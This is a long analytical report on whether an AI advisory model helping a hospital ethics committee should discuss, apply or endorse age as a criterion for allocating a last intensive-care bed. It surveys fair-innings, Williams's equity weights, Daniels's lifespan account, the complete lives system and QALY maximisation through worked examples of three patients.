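# When an AI Should Reason with Contested Criteria Such as Age in Allocating Scarce Resources

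## The allocation problem and the ways age enters it

Intensive care units treat people whose organs are failing, and many hospitals have fewer beds than patients who would benefit from one. Joynt and Schwarz (2026) write in *Admission to intensive care* that demand exceeds supply from day to day in many countries, and that well-resourced countries faced the same shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic. During such shortages, staff have to triage patients, ranking them for treatment because they cannot treat them all at once. Ranking requires a distributive criterion, a feature of people or cases that decides who receives the scarce good. Chance of survival and order of arrival are two such criteria. Age is another, and ethicists have argued over it for decades.

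Suppose a hospital ethics committee is drafting a rule for allocating its last intensive-care bed and asks an AI language model for help. An advisory model like this one answers, drafts or recommends, while a person or institution decides. Most rules the committee might adopt will tend to treat a patient of 30 and a patient of 75 differently, even if the word "age" does not appear in them. Should the model avoid discussing age, mention it with a caution, or reason about it like any other consideration?

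Hospitals already use language models for diagnosis and treatment planning. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a problem similar to the committee's: choosing which of two patients should receive a donor kidney, given a short profile of each that includes age. They point out that such choices often have no single objectively correct answer, so a model that advises on them is doing something other than looking up a fact.

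### Three patients and one bed

Three patients need the committee's last bed. All three will die without it, and all three have the same chance of surviving with it.

| Patient | Age | Years gained | Quality weight | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| B | 75 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| C, who uses a wheelchair | 30 | 40 | 0.7 | 28 |

The last column counts quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the number of years lived by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the NHS in England, uses QALYs to compare treatments for different illnesses.

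POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, illustrates the calculation with an invented patient called Helen. Untreated, she would live three years at a weight of 0.61, or 1.83 QALYs. With treatment she would live five years at 0.97, or 4.85 QALYs, so she gains 3.02. The three patients would die without the bed, so if they survive with it, they gain the full 40 × 0.9, 10 × 0.8 and 40 × 0.7. If each has a chance *p* of surviving, the expected gains are 36*p*, 8*p* and 28*p*. These figures are undiscounted, so a year four decades from now counts as much as next year. Economists often give later years less weight, and a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year would reduce 36, 8 and 28 to roughly 19, 7 and 15.

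C ranks below A only because of a quality weight. In practice, such a weight starts with a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, on which people rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety at one of five levels. A "value set" then turns the answers into a number. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), interviewers asked 1,200 adults how many years of life they would give up to avoid various states of impaired health. Someone who considers ten years in a state equal to seven years in full health in effect gives that state a weight of 0.7. The worst state had a weight of −0.567, which means that respondents rated it worse than being dead. NICE is adopting this value set, Lamb reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

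In these interviews, people answer questions about their own health. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* distinguishes this from asking them how a health system should share out its resources, and the two questions can get different answers. C's 0.7 represents how people rate a life with certain limitations. The people who gave those ratings weren't asked whether wheelchair users should wait behind others for a bed. The 0.7 is also an assumption made for this example, and a real wheelchair user's score would depend on all five answers and could well be higher.

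Albertsen (2023), in *Covid-19 and age discrimination*, compares pairs of patients who need the same ventilator, and assumes that both want the treatment, that neither is more responsible than the other for falling ill, and that the hospital has already done what it can to find more capacity. This report also makes these assumptions, to keep other disputes out.

A and C have the same age and life expectancy and differ only in the quality weight. A and B differ in age, life expectancy and quality weight, so a committee that prefers A to B has not said which of these differences it based its choice on.

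### Three roles for age

Age can enter a triage rule as a clinical predictor of who will survive the present illness. Virtually all the scoring systems that doctors use for this purpose include age, according to Joynt and Schwarz. One of the best known is APACHE II, which predicts death in hospital. *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, a study of Scottish units, describes it as a scale from 0 to 71, on which age contributes at most 6 points and disturbed physiology up to 60. *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis* gives the age points as 0 below 45, 2 from 45 to 54, 3 from 55 to 64, 5 from 65 to 74, and 6 from 75 upwards. B would get 6 points for age, and A and C would get none. Since the example gives all three the same chance of survival, something else about B, perhaps a milder illness, must offset those points.

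How well age predicts survival is a factual question. Drawing on large European studies, van Oppen, Bloom and Conroy (2026) conclude in *Geriatric critical care assessment* that age alone is a poor predictor of survival past 80. Frailty is a better predictor. In the British data, 68 per cent of fit patients in this age group were alive after 30 days, compared with 58 per cent of frail patients.

Age can also serve as a stand-in for years remaining. The committee cares how long a patient would live after leaving hospital, and estimates this from age because it has nothing better. Lignou, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Age equality in UK healthcare policy and decision-making*, found in their review of British policy documents and research that decision-makers use age this way when they lack a more precise marker of benefit or harm. A rule can also take account of years remaining without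 mentioning age. Albertsen describes a framework, published by Emanuel and colleagues in 2020, in which doctors first compare patients' chances of survival, then how long they are expected to live afterwards, and draw lots if patients are still level. Under that rule, B loses to A and C at the second step, because B is expected to live 10 more years and they are each expected to live 40, and A and C draw lots. *Guidance on priority setting in health care (GPS-Health)* likewise leaves age off its list of criteria, but acknowledges that the listed criteria would together give some priority to the young.

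Age can also be a criterion in its own right. The best-known reason is fair innings, which Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, describes as the feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health. White and Lo's framework, which Albertsen also discusses and a number of US hospitals adopted, uses age this way as a tiebreaker. Among patients with similar prospects, it gives priority to those who have lived through the fewest stages of life, which it sets at ages 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. A and C fall into the youngest band and B into the third. In a tie, B would rank below them because of the 75 years B has already lived, regardless of the ten years B has left.

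People mix these roles in ordinary talk. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker* reports that most citizens asked about such tiebreakers wanted priority for patients who still had stages of life ahead of them. Some of them reasoned that younger patients do better in intensive care, which is a prediction about survival, not a claim about what anyone is owed.

To separate the last two roles, we can adapt a case from *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000), in which an older and a younger patient would gain exactly the same number of years from treatment. If A, the younger patient, has an unrelated disease that leaves 10 years at a quality weight of 0.8, A and B stand to gain the same number of years and the same 8 QALYs. A committee that cares only about years remaining, or only about QALYs, then has no reason to choose between them. If it still prefers A, it is counting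 age itself. Tsuchiya also considers a case in which the older patient would gain more. If A would gain only 5 years, a rule that maximises life-years favours B, but some theories that count age still favour A.

### Direct and indirect use

An allocation rule uses age directly when it counts a person's age itself for or against them, and indirectly when it counts something that varies with age, such as remaining life expectancy or the chance of survival. (Britain's Equality Act 2010 distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination somewhat differently.) A practical test is whether good test results can help an unusually healthy patient of 86. They can under a rule that counts the chance of survival, but not under one that excludes everyone over 85, even if the people who wrote it were thinking only of survival.

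Within a year, the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences moved from using age directly towards using it indirectly. Albertsen recounts that its March 2020 guidelines excluded patients over 85 from intensive care when no beds were left. In November, the Academy replaced this limit with a frailty score. Albertsen classifies the new version as indirect, and it mostly is, but it still makes some direct use of age. When beds were running short but some remained, a frailty score of 6 excluded a patient over 85 but not a patient of 70.

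Hospital practice can be harder to classify than a written rule. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* (Svantesson, Jarl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of 329 Covid-19 patients aged 65 or over at three Swedish hospitals. Intensive care admitted 40 of the 206 patients under 80 and 2 of the 123 who were older. After adjustment for frailty and other illnesses, age was the only factor still associated with admission. That looks like direct use of age, and for 47 patients the doctors did note high age as a reason, often only in a phrase such as "considering age". But the analysis did not adjust for the severity of the infection, so age may also have been a proxy for prognosis. The doctors were not choosing between patients for a last bed, since the county had expanded its intensive care from 14 beds to 38, and many of them thought that ventilation would only make a very old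 patient suffer. A note such as "considering age" could therefore reflect direct use of age, a judgement about prognosis, or a concern about suffering.

Age is also a contested criterion, meaning that it has serious ethical defenders but the law somewhere restricts it or much of the public rejects it. Williams defends its use, while Swedish priority-setting principles, as Svantesson and colleagues explain them, rule out chronological age as such. The quality weight that separates C from A is contested in the same sense. The chance of surviving the present illness is much less contested, so a committee that wants to avoid controversy might prefer to consider nothing else. In this example, that criterion can't settle the choice because all three patients have the same chance of survival.

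### What the model can do with the request

Faced with a contested criterion, an advisory model has three broad ways to respond.

- **Decline**: it refuses the request, or answers it while leaving the contested criterion out. The committee might get a draft that ranks patients by their chance of survival, settles ties by lot and never mentions age.
- **Flag**: it answers, and states that the criterion is contested, what its legal status is and who must decide on it. The draft might include an age tiebreaker, with a note that the committee should take legal advice before adopting it.
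- **Open reasoning**: it sets out the arguments for and against the criterion, applies it to the case and, if asked, gives a view. The committee would learn why some ethicists would put A and C ahead of B, why others would not, and what each position implies for its own rule.

These responses differ in whether the model discusses, applies or endorses a criterion. Discussing a criterion means explaining it and the reasons people give for and against it. Applying it means working out what it implies for particular patients, as the table above does for the QALY. Endorsing it means holding that the committee's rule ought to contain it. Scholars routinely separate these acts. The philosopher John Harris gave the fair innings argument its name and standard form, but Tsuchiya reports that he thinks the hospital should toss a coin if two patients both want to live. He would fall back on fair innings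 only as a "counsel of despair". Tsuchiya applies six proposals for favouring the young to the same pair of patients to see whom each would save, and a reader can follow her reasoning without assuming that she endorses all six.

A model that reports B's gain as 8 QALYs has applied a criterion but has not advised anyone to put B last. That advice would need its own reason. Flagging a criterion informs the committee of its status, without necessarily discussing its merits. Open reasoning involves discussing and applying criteria, and endorsing them only when the committee asks for a view.

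A model can also apply age without discussing it. Dickerson and colleagues asked their models to report a choice between two patients in a fixed format. A model that names the younger patient may have used age in any of its three roles, or may have relied on something else in the profile. Declining can have a similar result. If the model leaves age out of its draft and recommends that doctors rank patients by APACHE II, B still gets 6 points for being 75, and the committee may never notice.

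## The case for counting age: fair innings and complete lives

Anyone who wants the committee to count age itself has to explain why A should come before B even if both would gain equally from the bed. The usual explanation is that B has already had something that A would miss by dying now. The philosophers and economists who accept this disagree about what B has had, how to measure it, and how much it should count against other considerations.

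### Harris and the threshold of 70

Harris (1985), in *The Value of Life*, imagines one place on a dialysis programme and two people who need it, a widower of 70 who lives alone and a mother of 40 with three young children. He expects most readers to choose the mother, but he first argues against that choice with what he calls the anti-ageist argument. Everyone who wants to go on living has the rest of their life to lose. Nobody knows how long theirs will be, and each person values it as much as anyone else does, so people of 17 and 70 suffer the same injustice if they lose it against their will. Harris adds that if fire trapped a class of students and rescuers could reach only twenty, it would be invidious to take the youngest first, even if the students' ages ran from 17 to 55.

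Harris then sets out the fair innings argument, which limits this conclusion. He takes a reasonable life to be 70 years. Anyone who dies sooner has missed part of their fair share, and any years beyond 70 are a bonus. Everyone below this threshold should have an equal chance of reaching it. People above it should give way when that is the only way to help someone below it.

Under this rule, B comes last because B is 75. A and C are both 30, so the committee draws lots between them. Neither C's lower quality weight nor anyone's remaining years affects the order. If A were terminally ill and expected to live only one more year, A would still come before B, because a young person who is dying has not had a fair innings.

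Harris himself questions the choice of 70 as the threshold, using the example of two dialysis patients aged 30 and 40. Both are below the threshold, so under the rule the hospital should toss a coin. But the younger patient can argue that 40 years is a fairer innings than 30, and ask for the ten years that the other has already had. Anyone younger than a rival can make the same argument, which pushes the threshold towards zero.

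One reply compares a life to a mile run. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance than one who gets three, since neither can finish. Likewise, if a full life takes about 70 years, neither dialysis patient would complete one. Harris thinks this reply only partly works, because people also care how far they get, and someone who dies at 40 has got further than someone who dies at 30.

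His own solution is to leave the boundary vague. The younger patient has priority only where reasonable people would agree that the other is nearing old age and the younger one isn't. A patient of 30 would come before one of 65, but patients of 30 and 40 would draw lots. So would patients of 69 and 71, whom a strict line at 70 would separate. This makes the rule less arbitrary but harder to administer, because a committee would have to decide whether reasonable people would agree that a patient of 62, for example, is nearing old age.

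A threshold also has to rise as people live longer. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2017) report in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change* that 125 million people are aged 80 or over, and that the United Nations expects three times as many by 2050. They think that evidence about this group supports a firmer stance against ageism. If the committee raised its threshold from 70 to 80, B would be five years short of a fair innings and would enter the lottery with A and C. Harris accepts that ideas of old age vary between societies and change as medicine improves. A defender can therefore treat the threshold as provisional, but whether a patient of 75 enters the lottery still depends on where it is currently set.

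Wagland's *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life* discusses a more drastic objection from Oliver Leaman. If fairness means that everyone should live equally long, then long lives seem as unfair as short ones, and fairness would perhaps require enforced euthanasia for people who outlive their share. Wagland replies that the argument is better understood as a rule for sharing medical resources, and that once everyone has had a fair opportunity to reach the threshold, nobody has any reason to interfere with those who live past it.

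In 1985 Harris accepted the fair innings argument only as an exception. He was "inclined to believe" that respect for each person's wish to live comes first, whatever the length or quality of the life ahead. His exception, a "counsel of despair", covered a choice between someone who has had a fair innings and someone who has not, when both cannot be saved. Under that exception, A or C would get the bed before B. Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, reports that Harris later rejected the fair innings argument completely and held that age should never count, so a committee that cites him for an age rule is relying on a view he gave up.

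### Williams's weights

Alan Williams, a British health economist, wanted a version of the fair innings argument that a health service could use in its calculations. Oliver (2009), in *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules*, traces Williams's version to two of Harris's ideas, the fair innings and "double jeopardy". Double jeopardy is the worry that a health service that maximises QALYs penalises people twice for the same misfortune. For example, a man blind from birth has already had worse health than a sighted man. If both needed the same liver, the sighted man would get it, because the blind man's future years are given a lower quality weight.

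Williams starts from the health that people end up with, rather than how much a service spends on them or how it treats them. He counts health over a whole life, past as well as future. Since quality matters as well as length, he measures a person's innings in quality-adjusted life expectancy, the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the person can expect from birth to death. He assumes that society dislikes inequality in these totals and therefore gives an extra QALY more weight when it goes to someone whose lifetime total is low.

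Oliver gives the formula:

weight = (F ÷ H)^(1 + r)

F is the fair innings, H is the person's expected lifetime total, and r measures aversion to inequality. If r is −1, every QALY has a weight of 1 and inequality doesn't matter. If r is 0, the weight is inversely proportional to the lifetime total, so someone who can expect half as much health as another person gets twice the weight. Higher values of r favour people with low totals more strongly.

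Williams estimated a fair innings for men in the UK at 61 QALYs. The table uses his lifetime totals for men in skilled and professional occupations, with weights calculated for two values of r.

| Age | Expected lifetime QALYs | Weight if r = 0 | Weight if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.8 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 66.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 67.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 73.9 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

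Expected totals rise with age because a man who has reached 80 has survived risks that a newborn still faces. The weights therefore fall with age, slowly at first and then faster. A QALY for a man of 80 counts 11 per cent less than one for a newborn when r is 0, and 29 per cent less when r is 2. The size of the reduction depends on r, which is a value judgement, and Oliver notes that the literature has no widely accepted figure for it.

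The figure of 61 matters much less, because raising F to 70 would multiply everyone's weight by the same factor and leave every ranking unchanged. Objections to an arbitrary threshold, which are a problem for Harris's version, therefore barely apply to this one.

The formula contains no term for age, so it also distinguishes between people of the same age. Suppose that a boy born into an unskilled manual worker's family can expect 56 QALYs over his lifetime (an invented figure). With r at 0, his weight is 1.09, against 0.93 for the professional's son, so a QALY for him counts about 18 per cent more. With r at 2, it counts 62 per cent more. If a manual worker of 60 could expect 60 QALYs over his lifetime, his weight with r at 0 would be 1.02, against 0.92 for a professional man of 20. The older man would have priority because he would have less health over his whole life.

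The same reasoning favours men over women. Tsuchiya and Williams (2005), in *A "fair innings" between the sexes*, report that in many statistics women in the worst-off social class live at least as long as men in the best-off class. Women tend to have worse health, especially late in life, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of their longer lives. If women could expect 65 QALYs and men 61, women would have a weight of 0.94 and men a weight of 1. Many people who accept priority for the young would object to priority for men. Anyone who wants to favour the young but not men needs a reason to treat age differently from sex, and the idea of equalising lifetime health doesn't provide one.

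Williams knew that his proposal would give people like him lower priority. *One and done?* quotes him as writing that it "calls for self-restraint by us elderly", especially those who had been healthy all their lives.

To apply the weights to the last bed, we need each patient's lifetime total without it. All three would die without the bed, so each total is the quality-adjusted years the patient has already lived. Suppose A has lived 30 years and B has lived 75, both at a quality weight of 0.9. Suppose also that C has used a wheelchair since birth and has lived 30 years at 0.7. With F at 61 and r at 0, the results are as follows.

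| Patient | Lifetime QALYs if untreated | Weight | QALYs gained | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 2.26 | 36 | 81 |
| B | 67.5 | 0.90 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 21 | 2.90 | 28 | 81 |

Weighting raises the ratio of A's gain to B's from 4.5 to more than 11, which illustrates Williams's conclusion that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the old than efficiency alone does. C ties with A because the 0.7 that reduces C's future gain also reduces C's past total, and the two effects cancel when r is 0. With any higher r, C comes first. (The formula is meant for small gains, but recalculating the weight after each extra year gives the same order.) If C had started using a wheelchair only last month, C's past would match A's, C's weighted gain would be 63, and A would come first again. So Williams's weights can protect people with lifelong disabilities from double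 jeopardy, but not people who became disabled recently.

They also partly answer a common complaint about fair innings, that a long life may have been a bad one. Wagland compares a young man on whom society has spent a great deal with a woman twice his age who has had much less. Harris's rule would favour the man, though the woman could say she has never had her share. Williams's method would at least count poor health. If B had lived all 75 years at a quality weight of 0.7, B's total would be 52.5 QALYs, short of a fair innings, and B's weight would rise from 0.90 to 1.16. But B's weighted gain would be only 9, still far below A's. The QALY also measures only health, so it would not count decades of poverty or thwarted ambition that did not harm B's health.

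Williams hoped for one rule that would cover every kind of decision. Oliver asked 50 people, most of them postgraduate students, to make a series of choices between patients, and found that the rule they most commonly followed changed from one choice to the next. We can't learn much about the public from such a small and unusual sample, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a single formula could capture what people mean by fairness.

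### Priority that fades with each year

The philosopher Greg Bognar keeps Williams's sliding scale but applies it directly to years of life. His 2015 argument, as Davies (2016) describes it in *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims*, is prioritarian: the more of a good someone has had, the weaker their claim to more of it. If the good is years of life, a person's claim to life-extending treatment weakens slightly with each year they live. This view doesn't require an age at which rationing should begin, which Bognar thinks is impossible to set on principle. It also doesn't give the young absolute priority, since a much larger benefit to an older patient can outweigh the difference in age.

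B has had 45 more years than A and C and would gain 30 fewer, so B comes last under Bognar's principle too. A and C have equal claims. Harris would toss a coin between the dialysis patients, but Bognar's principle gives the 30-year-old a slightly stronger claim than the 40-year-old, though a slightly better prognosis for the 40-year-old could reverse the order. Bognar thus accepts a milder form of the conclusion that Harris was trying to avoid.

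He argues that if age-based rationing is justified, this is the best form of it, partly because it fits surveys in which the public broadly supports favouring the young. Davies notes that Bognar, in earlier work on age-weighting, acknowledged that people who hear that two patients differ only in age may assume the older one has had more happiness and opportunity as well as more years. Their answers might then reflect concern about those other goods.

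Davies agrees with Bognar but thinks his account is incomplete, because people can also have claims based on how badly off they are at a particular time. He draws on Dennis McKerlie, who imagines two groups that alternate between prosperity and misery. The groups are equal over their whole lives, yet the inequality in each period still seems unjust. Claims based on present need matter for pain relief or social care, where an old person may be much worse off than others now. They matter less in allocating the last bed, because any patient who goes without it will die. All the patients are therefore in a similarly bad position now, and how much life each has had can break the tie.

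*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* also refines the idea, by basing priority on the age at which patients would die without help. Their present age is only a guide to this. For the last bed the two ages are the same, because every patient who misses out dies at once, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose a treatment would add one year to the life of either a man of 50, who will otherwise die at 55, or a man of 45, who will otherwise live to 85. Priority by present age favours the younger man, whereas priority by expected age at death favours the older one, which seems closer to what people care about when they call a death premature.

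### Daniels and budgeting within one life

Norman Daniels, an American philosopher, defends age rules without relying on the idea that the old have had their share. *Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels, 1983) discusses the at least implicit policy of Britain's NHS at the time of not offering kidney dialysis to people over 65. Daniels compares two schemes. The first denies everyone over 70 several expensive life-extending technologies and uses the savings to develop all of them for younger patients. The second ignores age and allocates by medical need, so it can afford only one such technology or has to ration several by lottery. The first scheme looks biased against the old, but the second makes younger people less likely to reach a normal lifespan, which some would call a bias against the young.

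Daniels thinks it is a mistake to see the dispute as a contest between young and old, because people don't stay in one age group. In 1977, Americans over 65 made up 10.8 per cent of the population and accounted for 29 per cent of spending on personal medical services. Younger people, who would later be old themselves, paid for much of this. Over several decades, a health insurance scheme works like a savings plan in which members set aside care in youth for use in old age. The question is then how a prudent person would divide a fixed allowance of care across their lifetime. Daniels suggests that such a person might reserve some life-extending technology for their younger years, to improve their chance of a normal lifespan, and spend what this saves on better support at home in old age.

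A simplified scheme shows the appeal of counting age. Of every 100 members, 10 will need intensive care at 30 and would gain 40 years from it, and another 10 will need it at 75 and would gain 10 years. The scheme can treat only 10 of these 20. A lottery would save, on average, 5 from each group, gaining 250 years in total, or 2.5 per member. A rule that favors the young would save all 10 of the 30-year-olds, gaining 400 years, or 4 per member. It would cut a member's chance of dying at 30 for lack of a bed from 5 in 100 to zero, but all 10 who fall ill at 75 would die, rather than 5. A member who doesn't yet know whether or when they will fall ill has good reason to choose the rule that favors the young.

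This yields the same total as simply maximising life-years, but Daniels's argument is about who loses and who benefits. Following John Rawls, he holds that it is rational to take from one stage of my life to benefit another, but morally problematic to take from one person to benefit someone else. An age rule that applies to everyone throughout their lives only shifts resources between stages of each life. Daniels argues that this is why rationing by age differs from rationing by race or sex.

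His planners choose without knowing their age, health, income or idea of a good life. He doesn't rely on actual consent, because people sometimes agree to unjust treatment, or on the insurance market, where buyers would use what they know about their own health and families to get a better deal. He thinks the planners would protect the range of opportunities that is normal at each stage of life. This conclusion is less definite than a cut-off at 70. It would allow planners to ration some intensive care by age, but not to abandon old people, who also have a normal range of opportunities to protect.

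Daniels uses prudence to judge whether care is divided fairly between age groups. An arrangement is fair if a suitably ignorant planner would choose it for a whole life. To raise an objection, he imagines Olga, a figure skater who gives up her childhood for her career. We might call her imprudent, but it would be odd to say that she had been unfair to her childhood. If dividing care between age groups is like dividing it between the stages of a life, it seems that it can't be unjust either. Daniels answers that age groups, unlike the stages of Olga's life, consist of different people, so it makes sense to ask whether an arrangement treats them fairly.

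The account works less well for people who were already old when the rule began. Suppose the hospital adopts its age rule this year. B loses priority at 75 without having had priority over anyone at 30. Daniels treats this as a separate problem of fairness between birth cohorts, which requires roughly equal ratios of benefits to contributions. Brauer (2008), in *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health*, argues that the two problems are more closely connected than Daniels at first thought. A health service could reduce the unfairness by phasing a rule in over many years. A committee that writes a rule during a crisis and drops it afterwards can't do this, so Daniels's argument gives it little support. Harris's and Williams's arguments are stronger in this case, because B has had 75 years of life whether or not there was a rule.

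Wagland discusses another objection older patients might raise, that they have paid for their care through a lifetime of contributions. Nothing in the fair innings argument answers this objection, because the argument is based only on years lived. Daniels can answer that contributions entitle people to whatever package of care a prudent planner would have chosen, which might include little intensive care late in life. That answer would do little to satisfy B, who paid in under different rules.

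### The complete lives system

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into a working policy. It examines eight simple principles and separates those that are merely insufficient, because they ignore something relevant, from those that are flawed, because they count something irrelevant. First come, first served is flawed in practice because it favours people who are well informed and can travel quickly. Treating the sickest first is flawed in itself when scarcity persists, because someone who is healthier today may be worse off later, when nothing is left.

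The "complete lives system" aims to let as many people as possible live a complete life. It combines five principles: favour the young, consider prognosis, save the most lives, use lotteries between roughly equal candidates and, in public health emergencies only, give priority to people whose work will save others. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, which gradually declines for those who are younger or older.

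Persad and colleagues rank babies behind teenagers, although babies have had the least life. They think the death of a 20-year-old woman is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, because the woman has formed plans that need a complete life to fulfil and has received years of care and education that would go to waste. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), they explain why priority peaks in early adulthood. The case based on investment grows stronger until young adulthood and then levels off, while the case based on having had little life weakens steadily with age.

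Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar object that an argument from investment should also favour a diplomat or a business leader, since society has spent even more on their training. Persad and colleagues reply that they count only the investment to which everyone is morally entitled by a given age, such as basic education, so a poor teenager who went to a bad school has the same priority as a rich one. Kerstein and Bognar would also give infants lower priority, but on the ground that infants are not yet persons. Persad and colleagues reject this because the public could hardly accept it, and point out that choosing between a baby and a teenager feels tragic in a way that choosing between a person and a pig does not. Of their own two reasons, the one about plans seems stronger, because it concerns what the patient would lose, whereas wasted investment is largely a loss to other people.

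A and C are both in the highest-priority band, and both would live to 70. The system assigns no weights for quality of life, on the grounds that they would be intrusive and unfair to disabled people, so A and C draw lots. B comes last. If A had only a year to live, Harris's rule would still put A ahead of B, but the complete lives system might not, because it considers prognosis and one more year would not give A a complete life.

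Kerstein and Bognar also complained that the system gives too little guidance when its principles conflict. Persad and colleagues reply by going through their critics' test cases. They would choose an infant who would live to 80 over a 20-year-old woman who would gain only five years, because only the infant could have a complete life. The hardest case is whether to give one 20-year-old four more years or two 55-year-olds two more years each. They lean towards the 20-year-old but would accept a lottery.

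A committee could apply a precise rule consistently and still be ashamed of the result. Kerstein and Bognar's algorithm, for example, compares the ratio of life-years gained under two options with the ratio of lives saved. Suppose a hospital can either save 2 people for 30 years each or 80 people for a week each. The first option yields 60 life-years against 1.6, a ratio of 37.5. The second saves 80 lives against 2, a ratio of 40. Since 40 is larger, the algorithm selects the extra week for 80 people.

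Persad and colleagues distinguish their position from the age weighting used in the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), a measure of health that the World Health Organization endorsed. At that time the DALY gave more weight to life-years at some ages than at others, partly because the well-being of those age groups helps society to flourish. Persad and colleagues hold that a year of life is equally valuable at any age, and that fairness is the reason to give it to someone who has had fewer. On this view, the committee would still value B's next ten years as much as anyone's, and A's claim would be stronger only because A has had fewer years.

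They reply to the charge of ageism that it is unjust to treat 65-year-olds differently because of stereotypes, but not because they have already lived more years. They add that everyone who is 65 was once 25. The second point is Daniels's argument in brief, and it has the same weakness when applied to people who were 25 before the rule existed.

### From theory to a hospital rule

Few hospitals had adopted these ideas when Covid-19 arrived. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of pandemic guidelines, found fair innings in only a few of them. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society gave priority to patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, but only among those with similar clinical priority. The Canadian Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee made similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the criterion,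 and the ministry said it violates equal human dignity.

Doctors in Italy proposed age limits for ventilators and met with a hostile response. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes the proposal as an example of Harris's argument, but an age limit may instead rest on a prediction about who would survive ventilation.

Svantesson and colleagues, who reviewed Swedish intensive-care records, argue that chronological age remains directly relevant to equity, particularly if society ought to give everyone the opportunity for an equally good and long life. *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?* cites several scholars for the broader claim that the standard versions of all the common principles of distribution favour younger life when other things are equal. In a hospital, however, patients rarely differ in age alone. Lignou and colleagues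 reviewed British policy and found little sign that decision-makers had openly considered the ethical tensions over age. They doubt that any detailed rule could suit every context, so they would leave the substantive decisions to careful procedures.

The kind of decision an age rule would govern also matters. *Healthcare Priorities* separates the view that doctors should save a young patient before an old one from the view that public spending should favour the young in general, and notes that the second is less common. Persad and colleagues designed their system for resources like hearts and flu vaccines, where giving one to B means denying it to A, and thought it premature to extend the system to health care as a whole. Money is different because a government can move it from roads to hospitals, so refusing B an expensive drug may not save any younger patient.

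## The case for counting life-years and quality of life

Williams's weights adjust a simpler rule that many health economists start from. Under this rule, a health service should use its money, beds and organs to gain as many QALYs as possible, and count each QALY the same whoever gains it. The committee would therefore give the last bed to A, who stands to gain 36 QALYs, ahead of C with 28 and B with 8. B's age and C's wheelchair would affect this order even if nobody on the committee mentioned them.

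### Every QALY counts the same

Defenders of the rule can present it as a form of equality because, as Tsuchiya explains, a QALY has the same value no matter who gets it. A surgeon's extra year in full health counts as much as a cleaner's, and a patient gets no advantage from a famous name or a persistent family.

Defenders also point to the patients who go without. Suppose a health service has £1 million left and can buy one drug at £50,000 per QALY or another at £25,000. The more expensive drug would gain 20 QALYs and the cheaper one 40. If the service buys the more expensive drug because its patients campaigned better, other patients, who are harder to identify but just as real, lose 40 QALYs so that these patients can gain 20.

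Few people outside health economics seem to think about the care that a newly approved treatment displaces. NICE commissioned a public dialogue in 2025, in which 30 people attended up to ten hours of workshops on how much extra priority severe illness deserves. Very few had realised that a NICE approval brings the NHS no extra money and so displaces other care. Once they knew, many wanted NICE to reserve the extra priority for highly effective treatments. Thirty people can't represent the whole public, but the change suggests that people's views on priority depend partly on whether anyone has explained who would lose out.

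Age matters under this rule only when it changes the size of the gain. A hearing aid that improves someone's quality of life by 0.1 for ten years gains 1 QALY, whether the wearer is 30 or 75. A treatment that saves a life usually gains more for the younger patient, who has more years left. Tsuchiya, following Nord and colleagues, calls this effect "utilitarian ageism", without implying that it is wrong. In the terms used here, it is an indirect use of age.

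Fair innings weighting differs from maximising QALYs because it favours the young for having had less health so far. Suppose A would need the bed for five weeks, while five patients like B would need it for one week each. Saving those five would gain 40 QALYs and saving A would gain 36, so a committee that maximises QALYs would choose the five older patients. With Williams's weights and r at 0, the five would score 36 in total and A would score 81, so A would get the bed.

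Tsuchiya reports that McKie and others concluded that defenders of QALY maximisation cannot use the fair innings argument to justify the rule's effect on older people, because the rule requires doctors to save the older patient whenever that patient would gain more, and the fair innings argument never does. A defender therefore has to justify the effect by the extra health alone. The philosopher Michael Lockwood complained that the rule "fails to be ageist when it should be", because he thought it did too little for the young.

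### The objection about age

Harris objects from the opposite direction. If people of 30 and 75 catch the same acute illness and both recover fully, the younger one will nearly always gain more QALYs, because they have more years left to live. Doctors who apply the rule will therefore repeatedly put older people last, even if they have no prejudice against them. Harris argues that the number of years people have left is no reason to choose between them when they both want to live.

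Defenders can reply that an older patient doesn't always lose. B would come first if A had only five years to live, and five patients like B would come before A in the example above. Discounting later years also narrows A's lead over B. Still, in most choices between a patient of 30 and one of 75, ranking by remaining years will give the same result as ranking by age. Defenders can justify this to B by saying that someone else would gain more, but they still leave B without the chance of treatment that Harris thinks B should have.

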